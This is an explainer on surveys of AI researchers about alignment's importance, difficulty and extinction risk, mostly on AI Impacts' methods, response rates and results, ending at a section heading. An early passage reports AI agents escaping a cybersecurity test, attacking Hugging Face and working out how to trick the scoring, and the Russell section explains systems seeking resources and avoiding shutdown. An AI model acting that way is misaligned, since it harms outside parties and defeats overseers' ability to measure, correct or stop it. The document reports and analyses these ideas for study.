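# Surveys of AI and safety researchers on the difficulty and progress of alignment

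## What the surveys ask and how to read their results

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Since 2016, several groups have surveyed machine-learning researchers and AI safety specialists about how much alignment matters, how hard it is, whether the work is going well, and how bad the outcome could be. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the longest-running series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The paper on the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

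### What alignment means

An AI system can pursue the literal terms of a task in a way that defeats its purpose. In July 2026, for example, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped the closed environment of an OpenAI cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI invited two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Their findings appear in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report. About 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test awarded points and to trick it.

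Such a test is meant to measure how good the agents are at cybersecurity. An agent that obtains the scoring rules and produces whatever earns full marks has followed the instruction to score well, but the examiners have learned little about its skill, and another company has to deal with a break-in.

In the extreme version, a thought experiment retold in Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, someone tells a superintelligent machine to maximize paper clip production, and it eventually turns all matter on Earth, including people, into paper clips. Researchers call the general problem misalignment.

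Definitions of alignment vary, which can affect how researchers answer survey questions. AI Impacts described the problem to its respondents with a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about machines that deliver exactly what is requested. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* defines alignment more broadly, as whether a system will keep behaving according to human intentions and values as its capabilities increase. A researcher could reasonably think the first problem is manageable and the second is very hard.

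### Four questions that get mixed up

People often speak of "how worried researchers are about alignment" as if that were one quantity. It covers at least four:

- How important is the problem?
- How hard is it?
- Is work on it on course?
- How likely is disaster?

A person's answer to one of these questions is a poor guide to their answers to the others. Someone might think alignment is extremely hard and still put the chance of disaster low, because they expect powerful AI to be a century away or expect companies to hold back systems they can't control. Someone else might think alignment is fairly easy but disaster is likely, because companies in a race will skip the work. The question about being on course compares how fast AI systems become more capable with how fast the methods for controlling them improve, so alignment research can make real advances every year and still fall behind.

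Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave separate answers to two of the four in September 2026. Financial Express reports that Hubinger's personal estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade is more than 10%. Hubinger also said that researchers do not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and are not clearly on track to get one. But Hubinger rates the risk from today's models as low, which is consistent with the extinction estimate because that estimate concerns future systems.

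Questions about how important a risk is also measure something different from questions about how likely it is. In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that O'Donovan and colleagues published in 2025, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry in answer to an open question. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, about half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something comparably bad. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the 2024 results, points out that the findings are compatible, because a person can take an extreme risk seriously while worrying more about other problems day to day. The two surveys also used different samples and methods.

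### Which disaster, and which AI

In its most widely reported question, AI Impacts asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", called an *extinction-level outcome* here. This definition also covers a future in which everyone survives but humanity permanently loses control of its fate, so a newspaper misstates the result if it reports it as "the chance that AI kills everyone". AI Impacts also asks some respondents other versions of the question, including one limited to the next hundred years.

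Similar percentages don't show agreement if they refer to different events, as these three estimates do. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is for the death of all humans within ten years. The median published researcher in 2024 gave 10% for an extinction-level outcome with no deadline. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative got 10% from more than 270 AI experts for over a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses within five years, if nobody adds further safeguards.

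Many of the questions also depend on how they define advanced AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the report by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, says *high-level machine intelligence* exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The surveys ask respondents to leave aside jobs that inherently call for a human, such as sitting on a jury. Respondents are also asked to consider whether the technology is feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopts it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

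This is a very high bar, and respondents don't expect machines to meet it soon, though the forecast date has moved earlier with each survey. Portfolio reports that respondents collectively gave it a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2047 in the 2023 survey and by 2042 in the 2024 survey. Respondents who judge the consequences of such machines are therefore probably picturing a system from the 2040s rather than next year's model.

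### Two populations

Respondents to these surveys come from two groups. *Published researchers* are invited because they have papers at AI or language-technology venues, whatever their views on safety. *Safety specialists*, including alignment researchers, work mainly on reducing risks from advanced AI.

The overlap between AI researchers and safety specialists is small. AI Impacts asked its 2023 respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 10.3% chose the top answer, which describes the subject as a particular interest. AI Impacts treats that figure as a rough upper limit on the share of safety specialists in the sample.

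Each group has a weakness as a source of evidence. Safety specialists know the arguments and the research, but many of them took up the work because they already thought the danger serious, so their answers partly reflect why they chose the job. Published researchers weren't selected this way, but many have barely considered the topic. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, which could bias results in the other direction. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 survey, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey.

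Surveys also differ in how they recruit participants. AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach from a fixed list of venues, while projects aimed at specialists tend to recruit through personal networks. When the nonprofit Palisade Research filmed interviews with current and former staff of the big AI laboratories in 2026, it found people through its own contacts, and those with something to say were the most likely to agree. According to SMARTmania, Palisade concedes that the sample is unrepresentative and weighted toward safety teams.

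*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives one indication of how much self-selection can affect survey results. Before an event on the subject at Harvard University, attendees answered a question adapted from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. They gave an extinction-level outcome a mean probability of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the published researchers in the earlier survey. Altered wording, multiple-choice ranges in place of free numbers, and two years of AI progress may explain part of the gap, but the attendees' choice to come very likely contributed too.

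Pooling the two populations would therefore produce a number with no clear meaning. With 44 specialists and 1,580 published researchers, the specialists would barely affect a simple average. Weighting the groups equally would give a compromise that neither group holds, and its value would depend entirely on the choice of weights. Reporting both results and comparing them is more informative.

### Scales, averages and who replies

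Questions about importance or priority usually offer an ordered set of answers, such as a scale from "strongly disagree" through a neutral midpoint to "strongly agree". The headline figure is typically the share of respondents who chose any level of agreement, which hides how strongly they agree. For example, 60% agreement can mean 55% mild and 5% strong, or the reverse. The answers have an order but no fixed spacing, so averaging them as if they were numbers is risky. The same caution applies to other scales, for instance when Grace and colleagues combine respondents who chose "substantial" concern with those who chose "extreme".

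Results from probability questions can also mislead, because the median and the mean can differ widely. If five researchers put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 70%, the median (the middle answer) is 5% and the mean (the sum divided by five) is 17.6%. If the most pessimistic researcher drops from 70% to 20%, the mean falls to 7.6% and the median doesn't change. The real answers in 2023 were similarly skewed, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. The median describes a typical respondent, while the mean also reflects how large that minority is and how high its answers are.

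Medians can also jump. Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the median answer to this question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only slightly, to 18.3%, so it would be misleading to say that researchers' fear of extinction doubled in a year. People seem to favor round numbers, so the median tends to stay at one round number until enough answers change, then jumps to the next. Portfolio reports that 51% of the 2024 respondents gave at least 10% when the three versions of the question are combined. If two in every hundred had said 5% instead, the combined median would have fallen below 10%.

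The *response rate* is the share of people invited who answered. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a rate of about 10%. Removing people it had invited by mistake left 1,580. The 2023 rate was 15%. For comparison, AI Impacts cites Hamilton's (2003) analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%.

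A low response rate skews the results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't, a problem called *non-response bias*. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, illustrated how large this bias might be in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 results. About 40% of respondents had given at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply, the true share would be closer to 20%.

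If 200 of 1,000 researchers are worried, and 30% of the worried reply but only 10% of the rest do, the survey gets 60 worried replies and 80 others. It would then show 43% worried when the truth is 20%. The overall response rate would be 14%, close to the real one, so this bias can't be detected from the response rate alone. AI Impacts has a decent reply, which is that respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought, and so had little reason to seek out the survey, produced the same 5% median as everyone else. That is good evidence for the median but weaker evidence for the 40%, which could still be too high.

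Finally, a *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by a change in wording that should not matter. AI Impacts looks for these by giving different versions of a question to random subsets of respondents. In 2023, some respondents gave the probability of high-level machine intelligence by each of several years, while others were given probabilities and gave the years. The two versions should produce the same forecast, but Grace and colleagues found the 50% date to be 34 years away under the first and 17 under the second. Such a large gap is a reason to distrust small differences between surveys that used different wording. For example, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports a median of 5% for the chance that advanced AI turns out "extremely bad", compared with 2% in a survey by Zhang and colleagues that used a similar question. The difference might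 be due to the wording or the sample.

### The main surveys, 2016 to 2026

The newest large survey with published results is AI Impacts' December 2024 round, released in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its respondents answered before the AI progress of 2025 and 2026, and a year and a half before the attack on Hugging Face. A more recent but small poll, by the news site Cybernews, questioned 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey, reported in *Existential risk from AI survey results*, is an early survey of safety specialists.

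| Date | Survey | Population | Respondents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | Published researchers, two venues | 352 |
| 2021 | Bensinger | Safety specialists | 44 |
| June–August 2022 | AI Impacts | Published researchers, two venues | 738 |
| October 2023 | AI Impacts | Published researchers, six venues | 2,778 |
| December 2024 | AI Impacts | Published researchers, six venues | 1,580 |
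| Published 2025 | O'Donovan and colleagues | AI researchers | More than 4,000 |
| Reported 2026 | MIT AI Risk Initiative | AI experts | More than 270 |
| October 2026 | Cybernews | Authors of AI papers and preprints | 103 |

Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019, between the first two AI Impacts rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a forecasting panel, a fixed group that gives probabilities for events people can later check. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public.

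## How the AI Impacts surveys were run and who answered them

In every round, AI Impacts emails researchers who have recently published at leading machine-learning venues. Almost all the questions have stayed the same since 2016. AI Impacts emailed about eleven times as many people in 2023 as in 2016, while the share who replied fell from 21% to 15%.

### Three rounds of invitations

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported the first round in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They set out to survey everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 authors, and 352 responded in May and June 2016. The email offered a reward for completing a 12-minute survey but did not mention the survey's content or goals.

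In 2022 AI Impacts again surveyed authors from the same two conferences. Another research team wanted to survey the same authors, so the two teams split the list at random. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports about 4,271 people contacted and 738 responses, some of them partial. People who had taken the 2016 survey or the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues got a slightly longer version that repeated their old questions, so that AI Impacts could compare their answers over time. On the opening page, AI Impacts described the survey as a study of progress in AI that would take around 15 minutes, and asked for best guesses.

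The 2023 round added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, bringing the total to six venues. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from the venues' 2022 papers and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. After 1,607 emails bounced or failed, 18,459 working addresses remained.

Before the main mailing, AI Impacts tested whether offering payment would raise the response rate. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it offered $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen authors and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone, including those first offered nothing. It's not clear that a larger reward would have raised the rate further. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Grace wrote that a $100 offer the year before had lowered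 the response rate "if anything". Each author also got an advance announcement and at least four reminders. By October 24, 2023, 2,778 people had answered at least one question, which AI Impacts counts as a response.

| Round | Venues | People reached | Responses | Response rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | NIPS and ICML | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML, a random half of authors | About 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
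| 2023 | Six venues, all authors | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |

The 2023 survey's answers are probably comparable with earlier ones, even though it sampled a wider group of researchers. Of the 2023 respondents, 58% had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and Grace and colleagues found that this group's opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

### Why single questions have small counts

The complete questionnaire would take far longer than 15 minutes, so each respondent gets a random part of it. In 2016, for example, each person saw four of the 32 questions about when AI would be able to do a particular task. Those who reached the questions on what drives AI progress got three of the five, and AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists only 59 to 71 answers to each question.

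This has caused a lot of confusion about the later rounds. In 2023, 1,274 of the 2,778 respondents said how hard Russell's problem is compared with other problems in AI. Most of the others never saw that question, rather than choosing to skip it. AI Impacts got 1,322 answers to the first question about Russell's problem and 1,329 to a separate question about how much society should prioritize safety research. The total, 2,651, is almost exactly the number of people who finished the survey, so the software seems to have given each person one topic or the other. Similarly, the question about an extinction-level outcome had three versions, which got 1,321, 661 and 655 answers, a total equal to 95% of all respondents.

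On the ordinary questions in the 2023 survey, an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and the lowest rate for any question was 90%. Respondents saw a random selection of questions, so a small number of answers makes a result less precise but does not bias it. For a result near 50%, the usual margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 1,274 answers and about 8 points with 149, the number of answers to the main extinction question in 2022.

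People who quit partway could skew the results, since they might leave because of what they're reading. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey. AI Impacts considers a worst case in which the least worried 5% of respondents all quit early and the least worried 5% of those remaining skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still a 5% chance. This argument is much weaker for 2022, when only 536 of the 738 respondents (73%) finished.

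### How far non-response could move the results

The 85% who never replied are a more serious worry. A commenter called lilly argued under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about AI risk, so they may not have bothered to open the survey, and they would have answered it differently. Leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60% or 65% for this reason, and AI Impacts got 15% even though it paid people $50. Lilly wasn't persuaded by the reply that expert surveys usually have low response rates, since that might only mean that many expert surveys aren't very useful.

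Arithmetic alone can't answer this objection. In 2023, 57% of those asked said that Russell's problem is "harder" or "much harder" than other problems in AI. Since the question went to a random subset, 57% is a fair estimate for all respondents, who make up 15% of the people reached. Let *q* be the share of the other 85% who would have said the same. The share among everyone is then:

0.15 × 57% + 0.85 × *q*

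The result could be anywhere from about 9%, if none of the non-respondents would have agreed, to about 94%, if all of them would have. The range is 85 points wide because 85% of people didn't reply, and inviting more people would narrow it only if a larger share of them answered. The 21% response rate in 2016 still gives a range of 79 points.

Neither extreme is believable, but the majority would disappear if just under 49% of non-respondents thought the problem harder, compared with 57% of respondents. That would happen if people who think it harder were about 1.33 times as likely to reply as people who don't.

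A bias of that size is quite possible. Christiano, whose threefold example appears in the previous section, thought a threefold effect implausibly large for a survey presented as being about progress in AI. In the same comment he treated a ratio of about 1.5 as more realistic, because the largest gaps between demographic groups were around that size. Applied to the difficulty question, a ratio of 1.5 would put the true share at 47% if people who find alignment hard were more likely to reply, and at 67% if they were less likely to. So the survey is good evidence that roughly half or more of published researchers think the problem is harder than most, and weaker evidence that a majority do.

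Christiano also pointed out that non-response is less of a problem for comparisons between questions or years. If similar people reply each time, much of the bias cancels out.

### Evidence that the bias is smaller

The first part of AI Impacts' defence is that the invitation was vague. The 2023 email gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, but it named some of the authors and their affiliations and linked to past surveys, so a curious recipient could have worked out that the survey would ask about risk. In 2022 Grace sent some invitations with no logo and others with various logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its warnings about AI. Each version got a response rate of 8–9% before reminders, although AI Impacts concedes that this wasn't a careful experiment.

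In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before they had to answer a question, and only the third mentioned human extinction. Even if all of them left in protest, they would be less than 3% of the people reached, so they can't account for much of the nonresponse.

Grace and colleagues also checked who was missing. They looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and found some sizeable gaps:

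- People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- Women were 66% as common.
- Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted.
- People in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average.

According to the paper's abstract, most groups responded at similar rates, which seems to overstate the similarity for the first three. But uneven response rates distort the results only if the groups hold different views, and the differences on risk were mostly small. The median probability of an extinction-level outcome was 5% in both industry and academia. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among people with 20 or more years in their field.

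Women gave less extreme predictions in both directions, but they made up only about a tenth of either group. Respondents who studied as undergraduates in Asia gave a higher median probability of an extinction-level outcome (10%), so if too few of them were included, the survey would slightly understate researchers' concern.

A similar check for the 2016 survey found that women were 5% of respondents and 10% of non-respondents. Non-respondents had also been in the field longer and had 65% more citations on average. Grace and colleagues called the differences small and ruled out a large bias from the traits they had measured, but not from other traits.

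Opinions matter more here than demographics. The best evidence on opinions is the 5% median, mentioned earlier, among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This group had 621 people in 2023. The median was 9% among the 1,113 who had given the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought.

The paper also reports how many in each group gave high probabilities, but its table seems to contain a mistake. In the table, 71% of the top group gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 41% gave that much to an extremely good one. The same appendix puts this group's median for an extremely bad outcome at 5%, so 71% of them can't have been above 10%. Swapping the two numbers would make the figures consistent. The share giving more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome would then be 41% in the top group and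 34% in the bottom group, compared with 38% in the full sample. If that is right, and every non-respondent thought like the bottom group, the 38% would drop only to about 35%.

Another commenter on the forum thread, Joshua Blake, guessed that many people write 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". If so, two groups with the same median answer could still hold quite different views.

The check also can't detect people who stay away because they dislike the survey. In 2024 AI Impacts sent people who declined to take part a link where they could explain why. Only 12 used it, and two of them said one of their reasons was to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as advocacy for slowing AI. AI Impacts says this tiny poll suggests something like 10% of non-respondents might have such motives, though it doubts the true figure is that high. If it were, and all of those people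 rejected the idea that Russell's problem is harder than others, the 57% would fall to about 52%.

AI Impacts ran these checks on the answers about risk and the timing of advanced AI, but the paper doesn't break down the difficulty answers by how much thought people had given the subject. For a reader interested in alignment, this is the biggest gap, because the difficulty answers could easily follow a different pattern. A researcher who has never considered the problem might guess it's about as hard as other problems, while one who has studied it might have strong reasons to call it much harder, or might know of methods that make it look easier. AI Impacts has published the anonymized data, so someone could check.

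### Outside critics and funding

Several researchers criticized the 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many of them start from the viewpoint of someone who already fears extinction, and that some tell respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence will one day exist. The question on the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence does contain that assumption, but the three questions specifically about an extinction-level outcome don't, and their median answers were just as high or higher. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents analyze the risks carefully. AI Impacts more or less agrees, and advises treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

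Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey encourages speculation about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen or what the AI could do, and that such speculation draws attention away from urgent present-day problems. One of the three extinction questions does name a cause, human inability to control advanced AI, but gives no further detail. Grace replied that it's important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question.

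Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, criticized the choice of the six venues, which don't include FAccT or AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics. AI Impacts' checks can't address this, because they compare respondents only with other people who published at the same venues. Mitchell received an invitation but said she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that busy senior people would be underrepresented, and the citation figures support this. On risk, though, the highly cited researchers who did reply answered much like everyone else.

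Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organizations that support effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace and colleagues name Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as funders of the 2022 and 2023 work. Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supported the 2016 survey. AI Impacts says the FTX Future Fund encouraged the 2022 round but never paid for it because FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies effective altruism, told Scientific American that some people in AI are uncomfortable with the movement's focus on existential risk, which they say comes at the expense of other issues.

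Grace replies in AI Impacts' FAQ that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money goes to paying respondents to reduce bias, and Grace argues that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on that and then bias the results for a funder. This is a reasonable reply to the charge of rigged results, especially since the team registered its 2023 analysis plan in advance. It is a weaker reply to concerns about the choice of topics, which a funder's interests could influence without anyone being dishonest. On that point, Grace notes that half of the 2023 respondents had to rate everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

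## What published researchers said about alignment's importance, difficulty and value

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, AI Impacts showed some respondents the passage by Stuart Russell and asked how important the problem it describes is, how valuable it is to work on, and how hard it is. In 2022 and 2023, most of these respondents called the problem very important, and most called it harder than other problems in AI. Far fewer thought it more valuable to work on than other problems.

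### Russell's argument, step by step

Russell wrote the passage in 2014 for the website Edge, and AI Impacts has used the same excerpt since 2016. In it, he worries that machines will become very good at making decisions, not that they might become conscious. A good decision here is one with high expected *utility*, a score for how well the outcome meets the machine's objective.

People have to supply that objective, and they will probably leave things out because human values are hard to specify. Russell argues that when an objective depends on only some of a situation's adjustable features, a system maximizing it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those features, the result may be terrible.

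The smallest case has two variables and leaves one out. A warehouse has 100 staff hours a week to divide between packing orders (*x*) and safety checks (*y*), and each hour of packing fills 10 orders. The owner tells a scheduling program to fill as many orders as possible, so the program solves:

maximize 10*x*, subject to *x* + *y* = 100, with *x* and *y* at least 0

The answer is *x* = 100 and *y* = 0. The owner wanted about 20 hours of checks but never said so. The best number of hours is zero because each hour of checks means ten fewer orders and adds nothing to the objective, not because the program is hostile to safety.

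A weaker program would do less damage. If it could change last week's schedule by only five hours, it would cut the checks from 20 hours to 15, and the owner might notice in time. The argument concerns highly advanced AI because the harm grows with the program's ability to find better solutions. The owner could require *y* to be at least 20, but the program would then take hours from the next thing the owner forgot, such as training new staff.

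Russell says this will "often" happen, which is more accurate than "always". Changing a variable that doesn't affect the number of orders, such as the color of the walls, wouldn't help the program. If the machines jam without regular inspection, the program will keep some checks, but only enough to keep the packing going, which may be too few to protect the staff.

According to the passage, any sufficiently capable system will also try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it do its task. The warehouse program fills no orders while it is switched off, and it fills twice as many with 200 staff hours as with 100. Almost any objective gives a capable system these two incentives, a pattern researchers call *instrumental convergence*. This pattern makes omissions from an objective much more dangerous, because people normally fix a bad objective by stopping the program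 and rewriting it.

Russell compares the alignment problem to the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and found that this included his food. In Russell's words, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

### The three questions and their answers

Respondents first said whether the argument points at an important problem, choosing from two versions of "no" and three of "yes". They then rated how valuable it is to work on the problem today and how hard it is, compared with other problems in AI. Both scales have a neutral midpoint.

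| Question | Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Important? | No, not a real problem | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| | No, not an important problem | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| | Yes, moderately important | 31% | 24% | 32% |
| | Yes, very important | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| | Yes, among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| Valuable to work on today? | Much less valuable | 22% | 10% | 8% |
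| | Less valuable | 41% | 30% | 22% |
| | As valuable | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| | More valuable | 7% | 19% | 22% |
| | Much more valuable | 1.4% | 8% | 9% |
| Hard? | Much easier | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| | Easier | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| | As hard | 42% | 29% | 30% |
| | Harder | 23% | 31% | 36% |
| | Much harder | 10% | 26% | 21% |

The 2016 figures come from the original paper by Grace and colleagues, which prints "an important problem" where the questionnaire had "a very important problem". The figures may be slightly off, since for a different question in the survey, AI Impacts later published percentages that differed from the paper's by up to three points.

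In both 2022 and 2023, 57% of respondents called the alignment problem harder or much harder than other problems in AI, up from 33% in 2016. The share calling it at least very important rose from 39% in 2016 to 58% in 2022, then fell to 54% in 2023. Over the same three surveys, the share who thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems rose from 36% to 60% and then to 70%. In 2023, however, only 31% thought it more valuable, about the same as the 30% who thought it less valuable.

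In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 48 fewer people answered the question about the alignment problem's difficulty than the one about its importance. Even if all 48 had rated it easier than other AI problems, the share rating it harder would fall only from 57% to 55%.

### Which changes exceed the sampling error

Each survey questioned a sample, so the percentages would vary somewhat from one round to the next even if nobody in the field changed their mind. For two surveys with shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ and with *n*₁ and *n*₂ answers, the usual 95% margin for the difference is:

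1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

The 2016 paper and the 2022 results page don't give the number of answers to these three questions. The number of people who answered the question about prioritizing safety research is a reasonable stand-in. Grace and colleagues give it as 167 in 2016 and 263 in 2022. If each of the 536 people who finished the 2022 survey got one topic or the other, as seems to have happened in 2023, about 273 got Russell's problem, close to the 263 who answered the question about prioritizing safety research.

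The share answering "at least as valuable" rose from 60% of 263 people in 2022 to 70% of 1,321 people in 2023. The 95% margin of error for this change is 1.96 × √(0.24/263 + 0.21/1,321), or 6.4 percentage points. The 10-point rise is larger than that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The table gives the same calculation for the other answers, with margins rounded to whole points.

| Answer | 2016 to 2022 | Margin | 2022 to 2023 | Margin |
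| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very important or more | +19 | 10 | −4 | 7 |
| Among the most important | +16 | 6 | −8 | 5 |
| At least as valuable | +24 | 9 | +10 | 6 |
| More or much more valuable | +19 | 7 | +4 | 6 |
| Harder or much harder | +24 | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| Much harder | +16 | 7 | −5 | 6 |

All the changes from 2016 to 2022 are well outside the margin. Only two changes between 2022 and 2023 exceed it. Fewer people put the problem among the most important in the field, and more people thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems. Both changes would exceed the margin even if only 110 people had answered in 2022, so the stand-in numbers make little difference here. The fall from 58% to 54% in people who rated the problem at least "very important" could easily be chance. It would exceed the margin only if more than 1,000 people had answered in 2022, and the whole survey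 had 738 respondents.

Both changes fit a general move toward the middle, though they seem to contradict each other. The share answering "moderately important" rose by 8 points, while the shares for the answers on either side of it, taken together, fell. The share answering "as valuable" rose by 6 points, mostly because fewer respondents chose "less valuable". Respondents also gave less extreme forecasts of the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence. Grace and colleagues found that the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the mean for an extremely good outcome fell slightly.

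One possible reason is that the 2023 survey covered four more venues. Grace and colleagues print a comparison to show that this made little difference, but it is about when AI will be able to do various tasks and jobs, not about Russell's problem. AI Impacts also changed the order of some questions in 2023. The margins of error don't account for either change or for non-response.

The rise between 2016 and 2022 is too large for such explanations, but newcomers with different views probably account for much of it, so it doesn't mean that many individuals changed their minds. The 1,634 researchers AI Impacts reached in 2016 could make up at most about a fifth of the roughly 8,500 people eligible in 2022, half of whom it contacted. Suppose all 1,634 were still publishing and had come to see the problem as very important, while the newcomers answered as the 2016 respondents had. The overall share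 would then have reached only about 51%, compared with the 58% observed.

### Why an important, hard problem might not be more valuable to work on

In 2023, 54% of respondents called the alignment problem at least very important, and 31% called it more valuable to work on than other problems. Because the same people answered all three questions, at least 23% must have considered the problem at least very important but not more valuable to work on than others. That minimum was about 31% in both 2016 and 2022.

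Much of this gap may come from the answer scales, since "very important" is an absolute judgment and "more valuable" is a comparison. A researcher who thinks most big open problems in AI are very important can consistently rate alignment as very important and about as valuable to work on as the others. In 2023, the most common answer to the value question was "as valuable".

That doesn't explain the 30% who said "less valuable", some of whom presumably thought the problem important. The value of extra work on a problem depends on both what is at stake and how much difference the work would make. If solving problem A is worth 100 units and an extra year of work raises the chance of solving it by 0.1 percentage points, the expected gain is 0.1 units. If solving problem B is worth only 10 units but the same work raises the chance by 2 points, the expected gain is 0.2 units. The year is better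 spent on problem B, even though problem A is ten times as important.

There are several reasons a researcher might expect extra work on Russell's problem to achieve little.

Some respondents may have given low value ratings because they thought it was too early to work on the problem, but changes between surveys suggest this wasn't the main reason. The question asks about the value of working on the problem "today", and in 2016 respondents collectively expected high-level machine intelligence to be 45 years away. Someone could reasonably leave the problem to people who will know what the machines look like. If that were the main reason for low ratings, the ratings should have risen most when the expected wait shrank most. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date moved from 2061 to 2060, so the wait shrank by about seven years, and the share answering "at least as valuable" rose by 24 points.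 In the following year, the wait shrank by 14 years and the share rose by only 10 points.

**There may be no promising way to approach the problem.** In 2016 nobody had a system like the one Russell describes, so it was hard to run experiments on the problem. By October 2023 researchers could study chatbots that followed instructions in ordinary language and sometimes misread them. This explanation fits the change from 2022 to 2023 fairly well, since researchers came to see the problem as more worth working on but no less hard. It fits the earlier period less well, because perceived difficulty rose along with value.

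Some respondents may see alignment as someone else's job. The question is about value in general, but a specialist in medical imaging may answer about their own work. Others may think the problem belongs to the companies building the most advanced systems, or to philosophers and governments, because it depends partly on what people value. The researchers could test this by asking respondents separately how valuable the work would be for them and for the field.

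Researchers' ratings of the value of working on the problem rose, which Grace and colleagues describe as the problem becoming more "urgent". Value and urgency aren't quite the same, because a researcher who sees no way to make progress could think the problem extremely urgent and still expect little from working on it.

### The dispute over what the answers mean

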